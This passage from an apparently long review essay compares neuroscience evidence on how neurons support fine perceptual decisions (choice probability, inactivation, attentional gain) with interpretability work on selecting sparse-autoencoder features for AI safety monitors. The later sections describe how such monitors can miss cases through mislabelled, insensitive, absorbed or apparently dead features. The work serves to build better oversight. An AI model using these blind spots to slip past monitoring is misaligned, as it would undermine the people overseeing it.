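Regan and Beverley's *Postadaptation orientation discrimination* (1985) is an early experiment of this kind that tested how people judge the tilt of lines. Jazayeri and Movshon cite it as evidence that people doing fine discrimination make more effective use of neurons tuned away from the stimulus. Using moving dots, Hol and Treue (2001) found that adaptation impaired the detection of a motion most when the adapting motion had the same direction, but impaired fine discrimination most when the adapting motion was in a direction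 away from both alternatives.

Adaptation is imprecise, however, because it can affect several stages of visual processing at once and can shift a neuron's preferred direction as well as weaken its response. Jazayeri and Movshon (2007), in *Integration of sensory evidence in motion discrimination*, instead added a second motion to the dots, so weak that people could barely detect it, and measured how far it pushed their answers towards one alternative or the other.

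In the coarse task, people judged whether the dots were moving left or right. In the fine task, they chose between directions 10° to the left and right of straight up. Three people did each task, completing roughly 5,000 trials each. In the coarse task, hidden motion had the most influence when it was close to left or right, and a negligible effect when it was close to vertical. In the fine task, it had the most influence when it was 30° to 60° from straight up. Hidden motion in those directions biased people more than equally weak motion toward one of the alternatives would have.

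This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters caused the change in people's answers. The hidden motion was irrelevant to the task, and people received feedback only on the main motion. But even weak motion in one direction activates neurons with a wide range of preferred directions, so the result doesn't identify the neurons responsible. The directions tested were 30° apart, too far apart to locate the peak precisely, and the results differed among the three people. For two of them, horizontal motion still had about as much effect as motion towards one of the alternatives.

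The peak was also closer to the boundary than the 2006 model predicted. Jazayeri and Movshon suggest that people used neurons with narrower tuning than the model assumed, which is plausible, but they proposed this after seeing the data. The experiment therefore supports the shift from the alternatives to their flanks more strongly than it supports the model's equation.

### An illusion caused by a fine judgment

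If the brain gives extra weight to neurons tuned to either side of a boundary, a stimulus near the boundary might appear further from it than it is. Jazayeri and Movshon tested this in *A new perceptual illusion reveals mechanisms of sensory decoding* (2007) with six people, who completed about 8,000 trials each. Each trial showed moving dots and a bar marking a boundary. On any given trial, 3%, 6% or 12% of the dots moved together in a direction within 22° of the boundary. People first reported whether the motion was clockwise or counterclockwise of the boundary. On about 30% of trials, they then turned a line to show the direction they had seen.

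People's estimates of the direction of motion were too far from the boundary, on the side they had just chosen. The error was larger when the first judgment was harder, because the motion was weaker or its direction was closer to the boundary. For each person, Jazayeri and Movshon described the sensory evidence as a bell-shaped distribution around the true direction and multiplied it by a weighting curve with a peak on each side of the boundary. They took the highest point of the result as the predicted estimate. A single weighting curve per person accounted for the average estimates at all three strengths of motion.

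Two other people then made a coarse first judgment about whether the dots moved towards the bar or in roughly the opposite direction. The directions near the bar were the same as before, but their estimates now shifted towards it. This makes it unlikely that the bar itself distorted how the visual system represented the motion, although two people is a very small sample.

It is less clear that the illusion comes from neurons tuned away from the boundary, because people may have wanted their estimate to agree with the answer they had just given. Jazayeri and Movshon reply that a simple bias towards the previous answer can't explain why the error depends on the strength and direction of the motion, and that any bias complex enough to explain this would amount to the same calculation as their model.

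The reply is only partly convincing. Suppose the evidence points to 5° clockwise with a standard deviation of 20°, and a person who has answered "clockwise" rules out every counterclockwise direction. The average of the remaining directions is about 18°. With stronger motion and a standard deviation of 10°, it is about 10°, so this rule also produces larger errors for weaker motion. The rule does apply a weighting curve to the evidence, but the curve is a step that treats all clockwise directions equally and gives no special role to neurons on the flanks. The two accounts are not equally good, because this rule has more difficulty explaining the shift towards the bar in the coarse task. Still, the illusion is weaker evidence about neurons than the experiment with hidden motion.

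### Where attention increases the response

Attention changes how strongly neurons respond, and researchers call the size of the increase gain. *Search goal tunes visual features optimally* (2007), by Navalpakkam and Itti, argues that the best gains make the target of a search stand out from the surrounding clutter, which sometimes means boosting neurons tuned to something other than the target. In the traditional account, looking for a feature, such as a color or a tilt, increases the gain of neurons tuned to that feature. The paper argues that this strategy works poorly when the clutter is similar to the target.

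In a search for a bar tilted 55° from vertical among bars tilted 50°, a neuron that prefers 55° responds only 3% more to the target than to the other bars, assuming Gaussian tuning curves 20° wide. A neuron that prefers 60° responds slightly less to the target than the 55° neuron does, but it responds 10% more to the target than to the other bars. Boosting the 60° neuron therefore does more to make the target stand out.

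Navalpakkam and Itti (2006), in *A theory of optimal feature selection during visual search*, gave this search to four people who did not know the prediction. Occasionally, four bars tilted 50°, 55°, 60° and 80° replaced the usual display for 200 milliseconds. The task was still to find the 55° bar, but people reported the 60° bar significantly more often than the target. Boosting neurons that prefer 60° would explain this, because a 60° bar excites them most.

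The 80° bar was a useful control because people would have chosen it if they had been looking for whichever bar was tilted furthest. But after many trials of distinguishing the target from 50° bars, they might have remembered it as more tilted than it was. A distorted memory would lead to the same reports as a change in gain, so reports alone can't distinguish the two.

Brain imaging makes the gain explanation more plausible. Scolari and Serences (2009) tested the theory with perceptual experiments, and Scolari, Byers and Serences (2012) followed with imaging. Scolari's doctoral thesis, *Feature-based attentional gain is flexibly deployed in visual cortex*, brings this work together and reports that people direct attentional gain to whichever neural populations are informative for the task, including populations tuned away from the target when the alternatives are similar. The amount of this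 off-target modulation also correlated with people's performance on difficult fine discriminations, which suggests that the extra activity is useful to the decision. But a correlation can't establish that, and imaging measures the combined activity of many neurons.

*Attention selects informative neural populations in human V1* (2012) compares two tasks. When people judged a pattern's orientation, attention increased activity most in the population tuned 20° from the target, but when they judged its contrast, the increase was spread more broadly. Adaptation experiments, a quite different method, produced curves similar to the activity measurements for each task.

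Kozyrev, Daliri and colleagues later reported single-neuron evidence in *Strategic deployment of feature-based attentional gain in primate visual cortex* (2019). They recorded 113 MT neurons in two monkeys and analyzed 89 of them. Two patches of dots moved in directions 120° apart, both within the area of the screen to which the neuron responded. The monkey had to watch one patch, ignore the other, and report a brief change in the first patch's direction or speed. Compared with trials on which the monkey attended to a spot elsewhere, responses increased most in neurons tuned about 42° to one side of the attended direction, away from the direction to be ignored. A model that allowed the peak of the gain to shift away from the attended direction fitted the data significantly better than one that fixed it there.

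This supports Navalpakkam and Itti's theory, but distinguishing directions 120° apart is not a fine discrimination. The pattern was also the same whether the monkeys had to detect a change in direction or a change in speed. If attention selected neurons for the exact judgment required, the pattern might differ between the two tasks. Kozyrev and colleagues propose that the gain helps separate the attended motion from the distracting one, which both tasks require.

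Off-target gain is not a general rule of attention, since other studies found something closer to the opposite. *Parallel gain modulation mechanisms set the resolution of color selectivity* reports that work in people suggests attention enhances the response to the attended value and suppresses responses to its closest neighbors most strongly. The two findings may apply to different tasks, because according to the same paper, boosting the attended value stops being effective when the choice is among very similar values.

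### Recording groups of neurons together

Recording one neuron at a time doesn't show how the decision uses the whole population. Zhao, Yates and colleagues (2020), in *Stimulus-choice (mis)alignment in primate area MT*, recorded groups of MT neurons simultaneously and reduced their activity to a few shared patterns of fluctuation. This let them separate activity driven by the motion from activity related to the monkey's choice, and the two were not fully aligned.

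Levi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding*, recorded groups of MT neurons in two monkeys while changing which parts of a trial gave the most useful evidence about direction. The neurons' responses changed with the monkeys' strategy, but these changes did not improve the encoding of motion or follow from the brain reading direction out of MT.

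Neither experiment varied how close the alternative directions were, so neither contradicts Purushothaman and Bradley's finding about which neurons best predict fine judgments. But they make that finding harder to interpret, because some of the activity that predicts a monkey's choice may not be evidence the monkey used to make it.

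## Why predicting a choice does not show that a neuron drives it

A neuron's firing can predict a decision without contributing to it. The neuron may fluctuate together with others that do contribute, or it may receive a signal about the decision from another part of the brain. Choice probability can't distinguish these cases. In experiments, silencing some of the neurons that best predicted a monkey's choice had little effect on how well it chose.

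### Calculating a choice probability

Britten, Newsome and colleagues introduced the method in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* (1996). They recorded 299 MT neurons while four monkeys judged whether a field of dots was moving in one direction or its opposite. The stimulus has to stay the same across the trials being compared because it affects both the neuron and the answer. A neuron that prefers rightward motion fires more when the dots move right, and the monkey then usually answers "right". Comparing trials with different stimuli would therefore make nearly every neuron tuned for direction appear to predict the choice.

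Suppose the dots have no overall direction on six trials. The neuron fires 12, 10 and 9 spikes on the three trials where the monkey answers "right", and 11, 8 and 7 on the three where the monkey answers "left". Pairing each "right" trial with each "left" trial gives nine pairs. The neuron fires more on the "right" trial in seven of them, so its choice probability is 7/9, or about 0.78.

A single stimulus rarely provides enough trials. Britten and colleagues therefore took each spike count, subtracted the neuron's average for that stimulus, and divided by the standard deviation. This left only the fluctuations, which they could combine across stimuli.

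The average choice probability was about 0.55, and neurons fired about 7% more when the monkey chose their preferred direction. With Gaussian noise, 0.55 corresponds to a $d'$ of only 0.18. Between 25% and 30% of the neurons had individual choice probabilities that differed significantly from chance. Britten and colleagues took this as support for the idea that the monkeys based their choices on weak signals pooled from many MT neurons.

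### Neurons that share noise

Haefner and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, derived what choice probability measures in the standard model of a decision. In this model, the brain multiplies each neuron's response by a readout weight, adds the results, and chooses one option if the total is high and the other if it is low. One way to write the relation is

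$$\text{CP}_k = \frac12 + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{C_k}{\sqrt2}, \qquad C_k = \frac{\sum_j \Sigma_{kj}\,w_j}{\sigma_k\,\sigma_d}.$$

Here $w_j$ is the readout weight of neuron $j$, and $\Sigma_{kj}$ is the covariance between the noise in neurons $k$ and $j$, which is positive if they tend to fluctuate together. The standard deviations of neuron $k$'s response and the weighted total are $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_d$. $C_k$ is therefore the correlation between the neuron's response and the total that determines the choice. The sum covers every neuron, so neuron $k$'s own weight appears in only one term.

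Suppose a decision depends equally on 100 neurons and not at all on one other, and all 101 are equally noisy. If their noise is independent, each contributing neuron has a choice probability of about 0.55, and the noncontributing neuron has a choice probability of exactly 0.5. If every pair of neurons instead has a noise correlation of 0.1, these choice probabilities rise to 0.65 and 0.64. An experimenter would need a very large number of trials to distinguish the noncontributing neuron from the others.

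Shared noise also explains how single neurons can predict choices when the pool is large. With 1,000 equally weighted neurons and independent noise, each one would have a choice probability of only 0.514. *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements* cites earlier arguments that shared noise therefore dominates choice probabilities, which might then carry no useful information about the readout. Haefner and colleagues are more optimistic, because their relation lets a researcher infer the weights from choice probabilities and measurements of the shared noise. This requires good estimates of how a great many neurons fluctuate together. The original relation also assumes that the animal favors neither answer, but *A note on choice and detect probabilities in the presence of choice bias* (Haefner, 2015) extends it to biased decisions.

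A neuron can carry information about the stimulus and predict the choice, yet have no weight in the decision. Suppose neuron B is a noisy copy of neuron A, with the same amount of noise, half the slope, and a noise correlation of 0.5 with A. The best decision ignores B, because B adds no information about the stimulus beyond what A provides, but B would still have a choice probability of 0.73.

*Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses* explains that if the brain weights neurons optimally, each neuron's choice probability exceeds 0.5 by an amount proportional to its sensitivity. An efficient decision would therefore produce Purushothaman and Bradley's finding that more sensitive neurons had higher choice probabilities. The finding supports the idea that the brain uses the available information well, but it doesn't show which neurons the brain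 uses to decide.

### Decisions and movements that affect sensory neurons

In Haefner and colleagues' model, signals pass only from sensory neurons to the decision, but the brain also has many connections in the opposite direction. Zhao and colleagues looked for this feedback by examining when choice signals appeared in the part of MT activity that did not encode motion. Motion early in a trial strongly influenced the monkeys' choices, so if random fluctuations in the evidence had caused the choice signals, those signals should also have appeared early. Instead, the signals began to rise late and peaked at about the time the motion stopped, which suggests that the decision was affecting MT.

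Feedback can also distort the calculation itself. A neuron might receive no information about the stimulus, only a signal that the monkey has decided on "right". Because the monkey is usually correct, the neuron fires more on trials with rightward motion and appears to prefer it. An experimenter who then tests whether the neuron fires more when the monkey chooses the neuron's "preferred" direction is bound to find that it does, because the choice signal created the apparent preference.

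Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, separated heading and choice signals in monkeys judging whether they were moving to the left or right of straight ahead. They fitted each neuron's firing rate with one term for the true heading and another for the monkey's choice, and measured how strongly each was related to firing when the other was held constant. The neurons were in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) and in MSTd, a visual area next to MT. Tuning curves in the two areas look similar, but heading accounted for most of the tuning in MSTd and choice for most of it in VIP. Some VIP neurons fired more for leftward headings and more for rightward choices. In one of these neurons, the two effects cancelled and left a nearly flat tuning curve.

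If a neuron only supplied evidence for its preferred heading, its heading and choice signals should agree. Zaidel and colleagues tested eight combinations of brain area, type of motion cue and data set, and found a significant positive relation between the two signals in only one. They conclude that at least some choice signals come from feedback. Shared noise could also produce mismatches, since a neuron may fluctuate together with neurons that have the opposite preference. But inactivation experiments also provide evidence that a neuron can predict a choice without driving it. VIP neurons have higher choice probabilities than MSTd neurons, yet in earlier experiments, inactivating MSTd affected how precisely monkeys judged their heading, while inactivating VIP did not.

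Choice probability may also come from the movement an animal uses to answer. In the usual task, a monkey reports rightward motion by moving its eyes to a target on the right, so the judgment and the eye movement always go together. Laamerad, Liu and Pack (2024), in *Decision-related activity and movement selection in primate visual cortex*, found that the eye movement accounted for much of the choice probability in MT.

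Their 2023 preprint reports an average choice probability of 0.527 at recording sites where the monkeys reported the neurons' preferred motion by looking towards the neurons' receptive field, the part of the screen to which they respond. At sites where the monkeys reported it by looking away from the receptive field, the average was 0.488, slightly below chance. The two groups did not differ detectably in how informative they were about the motion. The difference in choice probability appeared with training. When the monkeys judged drifting stripes before they had trained on moving dots, the two averages were 0.513 and 0.512, and afterwards they were 0.550 and 0.487.

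After the training, inactivating MT also biased the monkeys' answers away from the affected part of the screen, so MT activity was influencing which target they chose, partly independently of the motion evidence. The difference between the two groups of sites appeared about 68 milliseconds after the stimulus, as early as the sensory response. An early choice signal is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that a neuron is supplying information about the stimulus.

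### Silencing whole areas

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) directly compared how well neurons' activity predicts a choice with how much the choice depends on that activity. They recorded from MT and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) while two monkeys judged the direction of motion. LIP had seemed a likely place for the decision to form, because its neurons' firing gradually rises or falls as evidence arrives, and changes faster when the motion is stronger. The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily stops neurons from firing, at sites where they had found typical neurons of each area.

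| Area | Average choice probability | Inactivation sessions | Loss of sensitivity to motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT | 0.54 | 6 | 68.5% |
| LIP | 0.70 | 21 | 3.7% (not significant) |

LIP predicted the monkeys' choices better than MT did, but the monkeys could do the task without it. Their performance recovered when the experimenters moved the dots outside the part of the screen affected by the MT injection, so the drug had not impaired them merely by making them drowsy. The LIP injections were also effective, because when the monkeys could choose freely between two remembered targets, inactivating LIP made them choose the target on the side of the visual field opposite the injection about 9% less often.

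Haefner and colleagues' relation helps explain the low choice probability in MT. In a large pool, each neuron may correlate only slightly with the choice even though the decision depends heavily on the pool as a whole. If the only goal were to predict the monkey's answer from a single neuron, recording from LIP would still be better than recording from MT.

A decision's dependence on particular neurons can also change while the neurons stay the same. Chowdhury and DeAngelis (2008) trained monkeys on two tasks that involved judging depth from the small differences between the two eyes' images. Wallisch and Movshon (2008) describe both tasks in *Structure and Function Come Unglued in the Visual Cortex*. In the coarse task, the monkeys judged whether a surface hidden in a cloud of dots was nearer or farther than the point they were looking at. In the fine task, they judged whether a disc was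 slightly in front of or behind the ring around it.

Injecting muscimol into MT initially impaired the monkeys' performance on the coarse task. After the same monkeys learned the fine task, similar injections did not impair their performance on either task, although the responses of MT neurons had not changed. Chowdhury and DeAngelis concluded that MT's signals were unreliable for the fine task, so the monkeys' brains switched to a better source and then used it for the coarse task as well.

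The two tasks differed in more than the size of the depth difference, since the coarse one required finding a surface among noise dots and the fine one required comparing two surfaces. The experiment therefore shows that learning one task can change which neurons another task depends on, but not that learning fine discrimination always does so.

Training can also make an area more important. In *The Contribution of Area MT to Visual Motion Perception Depends on Training*, Liu and Pack (2017) studied monkeys that had learned to judge drifting stripes. Inactivating MT had little effect on these judgments at first, but after some weeks of training on moving dots, it severely impaired judgments of both dots and stripes. They detected no change in how sensitive MT neurons were to the stripes. Recording those neurons' tuning curves would not have revealed the change in either experiment.

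### Exciting or silencing selected neurons

An injection affects neurons with many different preferences. Electrical stimulation can be more selective because neighboring MT neurons tend to have similar preferences. In Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003), stimulation made monkeys faster to choose the stimulated neurons' preferred direction and slower to choose the opposite one.

Stimulation can also show that neurons tuned to the same property differ in whether they contribute to a task. *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* (2004) compared direction and depth judgments in the same animals. In the monkey with the clearest results, stimulating sites with weak depth tuning strongly affected judgments of direction but had little or no effect on judgments of depth. Sites with strong depth tuning showed the reverse, so the neurons there contributed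 little to direction judgments even though they were in an area known for its direction tuning.

However, Katz and colleagues point out that the stimulating current can also activate connected areas, so an effect on the choice may arise elsewhere. An artificial burst of activity also shows only that neurons can influence a decision, not that their ordinary activity does.

Once an experimenter has made neurons sensitive to light, light can silence them much faster than a drug can. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (2018) reports that silencing small groups of MT neurons with similar preferred directions systematically changed both the monkeys' choices and their confidence. The effect weakened over tens of minutes, apparently because later stages of processing adjusted how they used MT. Some compensation occurred in less than a second.

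More recently, in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) used silencing to test the choice signal itself. In MT and V4, another visual area, they recorded local field potentials, which are slower electrical signals that partly reflect the input to an area and persist when its neurons stop firing. They calculated choice probabilities from the signal's strength in different frequency bands. Silencing the neurons reduced choice probability from 0.521 to 0.501 in the 70–150 Hz band but barely changed it in the 30–70 Hz band, from 0.526 to 0.521.

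The lower band supports a firmer conclusion, since a correlation that survives when local neurons are silent can't come from their influence on the decision. The loss of correlation in the higher band is more ambiguous because activity there closely follows local firing. Hou and colleagues plausibly interpret the loss as a sign that this band reflects signals contributing to the decision, but the correlation would also disappear if feedback had been causing the neurons to fire.

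### When silencing a neuron changes nothing

If an animal performs normally without a brain area, that area may never have contributed, another area may have taken over, or several areas may have carried the same information all along. Suppose a decision comes out correctly if either of two neurons fires. Silencing either neuron alone has no effect, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, but silencing both prevents the correct decision.

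Katz and colleagues checked whether other brain areas were compensating for the inactivated LIP. Performance without LIP did not change within or across sessions, as it might have if another area were gradually taking over. They also ran six sessions with both targets on the side served by the inactivated LIP, which should have limited help from the other half of the brain, and again found no clear impairment. These checks make slow compensation unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against compensation that is already complete when testing starts. The researchers acknowledge that parallel processing elsewhere could make LIP unnecessary in these tasks.

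Later work gives that possibility more weight. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* (2022) used four monkeys, two judging motion and two judging which of two targets had appeared first. Inactivation did impair their decisions, but the impairment faded on two time scales. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) cites two studies in which inactivating LIP on one side of the brain biased choices towards that side, and one that found no effect. Katz and colleagues' experiment shows that a monkey can judge motion about as well without the LIP neurons that best predict its choice, but it does not show that LIP normally plays no part in decisions.

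How easily a brain can compensate for a silenced area probably depends on which other areas carry the same information. According to Wallisch and Movshon, strong motion signals occur only in MT and a few nearby areas, while depth signals are widespread in the visual cortex. This would help explain why silencing MT badly impaired motion judgments in Katz and colleagues' experiment but did not impair depth judgments in Chowdhury and DeAngelis's monkeys after they had learned the fine task. A null result is therefore more persuasive when the experimenter has also silenced the likely substitutes and a control task confirms that the intervention had an effect.

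### Three findings that need separate evidence

Anyone assessing a unit should establish whether it carries information about the input, whether its activity varies with the decision, and whether the decision depends on it. The first test compares the unit's activity across different inputs that lead to the same decision, because otherwise a signal that only reflects the decision could be mistaken for information about the input. To test whether activity varies with the decision, the input must stay the same while the decision changes. This test should preferably include more than one way of reporting the answer, so that a particular movement can't explain the result.

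Only an intervention can show that a choice depends on a neuron, and it shows this only for the task and state of training tested. A specific change in the decision is good evidence that the neuron can affect it. If the decision stays the same, the neuron may still matter, because something else may have made up for its loss. Ablating a unit in a language model is the same kind of test.

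## Ranking units by how strongly they respond

The usual way to find a feature to monitor starts with the examples that activate each feature most strongly. Software gives these examples to a second language model, which writes a short description of the feature, as Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues explain in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). Someone building a monitor can then search the descriptions for a word such as "counterfeiting", choose a feature, and set an alarm for when its activation exceeds a threshold. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that ten examples per feature is a standard number, and finds that pipeline choices account for most of the variation in the descriptions' scores.

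The search can also start from a prompt. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) looks for features of Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, by entering a phrase and listing the features that respond most strongly to one of its words. For "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five are features for that bridge, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The best argument for this method is that it narrows 34 million features to a handful that a person can read.

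But all five respond strongly to the same word, and their ranking doesn't show which would distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from other bridges. Labels don't always identify the right feature either. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) compares five features from one SAE whose labels all mention coffee. The one labelled as references to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", barely responded to any of the coffee terms tested.

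### Do language models have tuning curves?

The case against relying on the most active neuron for fine discrimination assumed a bell-shaped tuning curve, which is flat at its peak. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested whether neurons in language models have such curves. They gave 17 open models, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40. In each model, the best neuron's activation correlated with the number at 0.68 to 0.98 on numbers they had not used to select it.

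The response shapes Wu and colleagues found depended on how they ranked the neurons. Ranking by linear correlation with the number, the obvious choice, turned up only neurons whose activation steadily rises or falls. A response that rises over the first half of the range and falls equally over the second has zero linear correlation with the number, however strong it is, so this ranking misses it. When they instead ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve fitted them, up to 43% of a model's top 30 had bell-shaped responses. Five of the seven Qwen models had none in their top 30, but every model had some among its other well-tuned neurons.

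The 43% may be too high, because neurons that rise quickly and then level off can also be counted as bell-shaped. A neuron counted as bell-shaped if a quadratic explained at least 15 percentage points more of the variance than a straight line and had its turning point well inside the range. An activation of $1 - e^{-n/5}$ never falls, but the best quadratic explains about 32 points more than a line and peaks near 27. Other neurons have real peaks, such as one in Llama-3.1-8B that responds most to numbers near 18. Its curve is almost the same when the prompt spells the numbers out as words.

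A neuron with a steadily rising response curve responds most at the upper end of the range, where the slope need not be zero. If the curve is a straight line and the noise is constant, Fisher information is the same everywhere, so the inputs that activate the neuron most are as informative as any other. If the activation follows the logarithm of the number, it changes 16 times as much between 2 and 3 as between 39 and 40. Wu and colleagues show that a logarithmic code would be optimal for an idealized model that receives small numbers far more often than large ones. A builder looking at such a unit's top-activating examples would probably name it "large numbers", although its activation best distinguishes small numbers.

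Above the encoder's cutoff, an SAE feature's activation always rises as the model's internal state moves in the direction of the feature's encoder weights. A plot of activation against some property of the text can still be bell-shaped, because the state may move along that direction and then back as the property increases. Many concepts that matter for safety, including counterfeiting, have no natural scale to plot activation against. Part of the slope argument still applies to these concepts: a builder should compare a unit's activations on the cases the monitor must tell apart, wherever the unit's maximum lies.

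In a language model, the noise in $d'$ comes from the different contexts in which a concept appears, and a small sample of contexts can make a neuron look much better than it is. Picking the best of many thousands of neurons favors those that happen to suit the sample. When Wu and colleagues picked the neurons most selective for particular concepts in one model, $d'$ was about 6 on the examples used to pick them and about 2 on new ones. On the new examples, several concepts scored below the level reached by meaningless pseudo-concepts.

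### What the strongest examples leave out

The ten examples that activate a feature most strongly can be a small and unusual part of what activates it. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 tokens in a corpus. The ten strongest activations, all above 20, are on text about banknotes, while 900 of the others are below 5 and on text about vouchers, tickets and stage money. The name "banknotes" fits all ten examples, but if a real counterfeiting request activates the feature at only 4, any threshold low enough to catch it would also flag many requests about vouchers.

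Some pipelines reduce this problem by including examples with weaker activations. Others focus on the strongest activations throughout. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks an image model's features by their average activation on the 50 image patches that activate them most, and later tests the effect of ablation on those same patches. This shows what a feature does when it is strongly active, but not when it is weakly active.

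A corpus may not contain the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a model that writes texts intended to activate a given direction. For 31% of 512 SAE features, the best of eight such texts produced a higher activation than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens. The method cannot fully replace a corpus, because it failed to activate 11% of the features at all.

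Other features appear dead because nothing in the corpus activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that this was true of up to 29% of the features in some SAEs for Gemma 2. They wrote new prompts for a sample of these features, using the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses in the model's output. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, the running state that each layer reads and adds to, but only 9% of those from the MLP layers, which process each token separately. In most of the successful cases, a prompt containing a single ordinary token was enough. Features that only look dead are a particular concern for rare kinds of misuse. If the corpus has few requests for help with counterfeiting, a feature specific to them may look dead or have only a few poor examples.

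Published labels can also be wrong about which inputs activate a feature. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs features, describes one feature as responding to web development instructions, but *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that texts written to fit this description did not activate it at all. The feature responds to code in the Dart programming language. *Follow the Features* (2026), which uses SAE features to choose training examples, looked up the four features it ranked as most important. Three had no recorded activations to check a label against. The fourth's top-activating examples were spaces before numbers and the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's", which did not clearly match its label. These individual cases don't show how common such errors are.

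### Features that miss similar texts

Even an accurate name doesn't show how often a feature fires when it should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this without using names. They collected 15 texts that activated a feature, including the ten that activated it most strongly, and asked a language model to write ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

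The test covered 2,061 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most scored well, but some features with clear meanings did not. Of the 1,347 that were easiest to interpret according to an automated test, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges confirmed that poor writing was not to blame. They rated 79% of 62 new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it.

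Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity: 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million features, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000. One known cause of missed texts is absorption, in which a general feature doesn't fire because a more specific one fires instead. A larger SAE gives a builder more precise features to choose from, but also more ways to miss a case by monitoring only one. For example, a monitor that reads only a "crime" feature could miss a counterfeiting request because a "counterfeiting" feature fires instead.

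These averages probably make features look more reliable than they would be in a monitor. Tian and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a success, whereas an alarm usually has a higher threshold. They also excluded features that fired on fewer than 15 texts in 2 million tokens, and those that often stopped firing when the texts were shortened. These filters removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs, including many of the rare ones that a safety monitor might need. A feature with perfect sensitivity can still miss much of the concept in its label. If all the top examples of a "harmful request" feature concern drugs, the test measures only how reliably it fires on requests about drugs.

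### What a feature does to the output

Top-activating examples don't show what a feature promotes, which is why Arad and colleagues gave each feature separate input and output scores. Both begin with $\ell$, the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most. To find them, the researchers pass the direction through the model's last step, which converts its internal state into a score for each token. The input score uses $T$, the tokens that most activated the feature in a sample of 20 to 100 sentences:

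$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

For the output score, they strongly amplify the feature while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They then find whichever token in $\ell$ the model ranks highest as the next word, and calculate

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}.$$

Here $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The vocabulary is so large that the bracketed term is almost 1 for any token near the top of the ranking. The output score is therefore roughly how much amplification raises the probability of a promoted token.

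Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 features in all. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Even the few features that scored high on both could have surprising effects. One, whose most promoted token was "contact", made the model keep writing "lenses".

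Features between these two groups of layers scored low on both measures but may still be important. A feature raises its output score only by promoting words on its own list, so one that led the model to refuse a request by influencing later layers might score close to zero. This limits the score's use for monitoring, because concepts such as "asks for help with a crime" don't correspond to any short list of words.

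The output score is more useful for choosing features to steer with. On the AxBench benchmark, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering result from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of the larger model and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. These are 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold improvements over Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered results. The nearly threefold improvement they report is relative to the lower results published by the benchmark's creators.

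Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked whether a better description could also cover a feature's effect on the output. They wrote descriptions based on the tokens that a feature's direction promotes or suppresses, and on the tokens whose scores changed most when they amplified the feature on random prompts. They compared these with descriptions based on top-activating examples for about 12,000 features and neurons in four models.

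Each description went through two tests. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average than the other five. For the output test, a judge model saw three sets of texts, one produced by amplifying the feature and two by amplifying other features. It had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

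Descriptions from top-activating examples generally did better on the input test and worse on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the methods usually gave the best results on both. Top-activating examples are therefore a good guide to what activates a feature, but finding them requires running a large corpus through the model, while listing the tokens that a direction promotes takes a single matrix multiplication.

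The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features. In 41 cases they were similar, in 23 the output-based description was a more general version of the other, and in 23 they described different but compatible aspects of the feature. In the remaining 13, the descriptions had no clear connection. One feature that fires on text about competition in business promotes words about war, which makes sense given phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so agreement is probably lower among features in general.

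Ranking units by response can also produce a different list from ranking them by effect. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English, removed them, and tested whether this harmed the model's predictions in that language more than in the other. They first ranked neurons by attribution, an estimate of how much each neuron's activity changed the output. Removing the top Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more in all 17 models, but removing the top English neurons harmed English more in only 5. They then ranked neurons by how much more strongly they fired for one language. For each language, removing the top neurons harmed that language more in 7 of 9 models. Ranking by response therefore did worse for Chinese but better for English. With only 12 test sentences per language, though, neither ranking is a secure basis for saying which language has its own neurons.

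### The dispute over selective units in image networks

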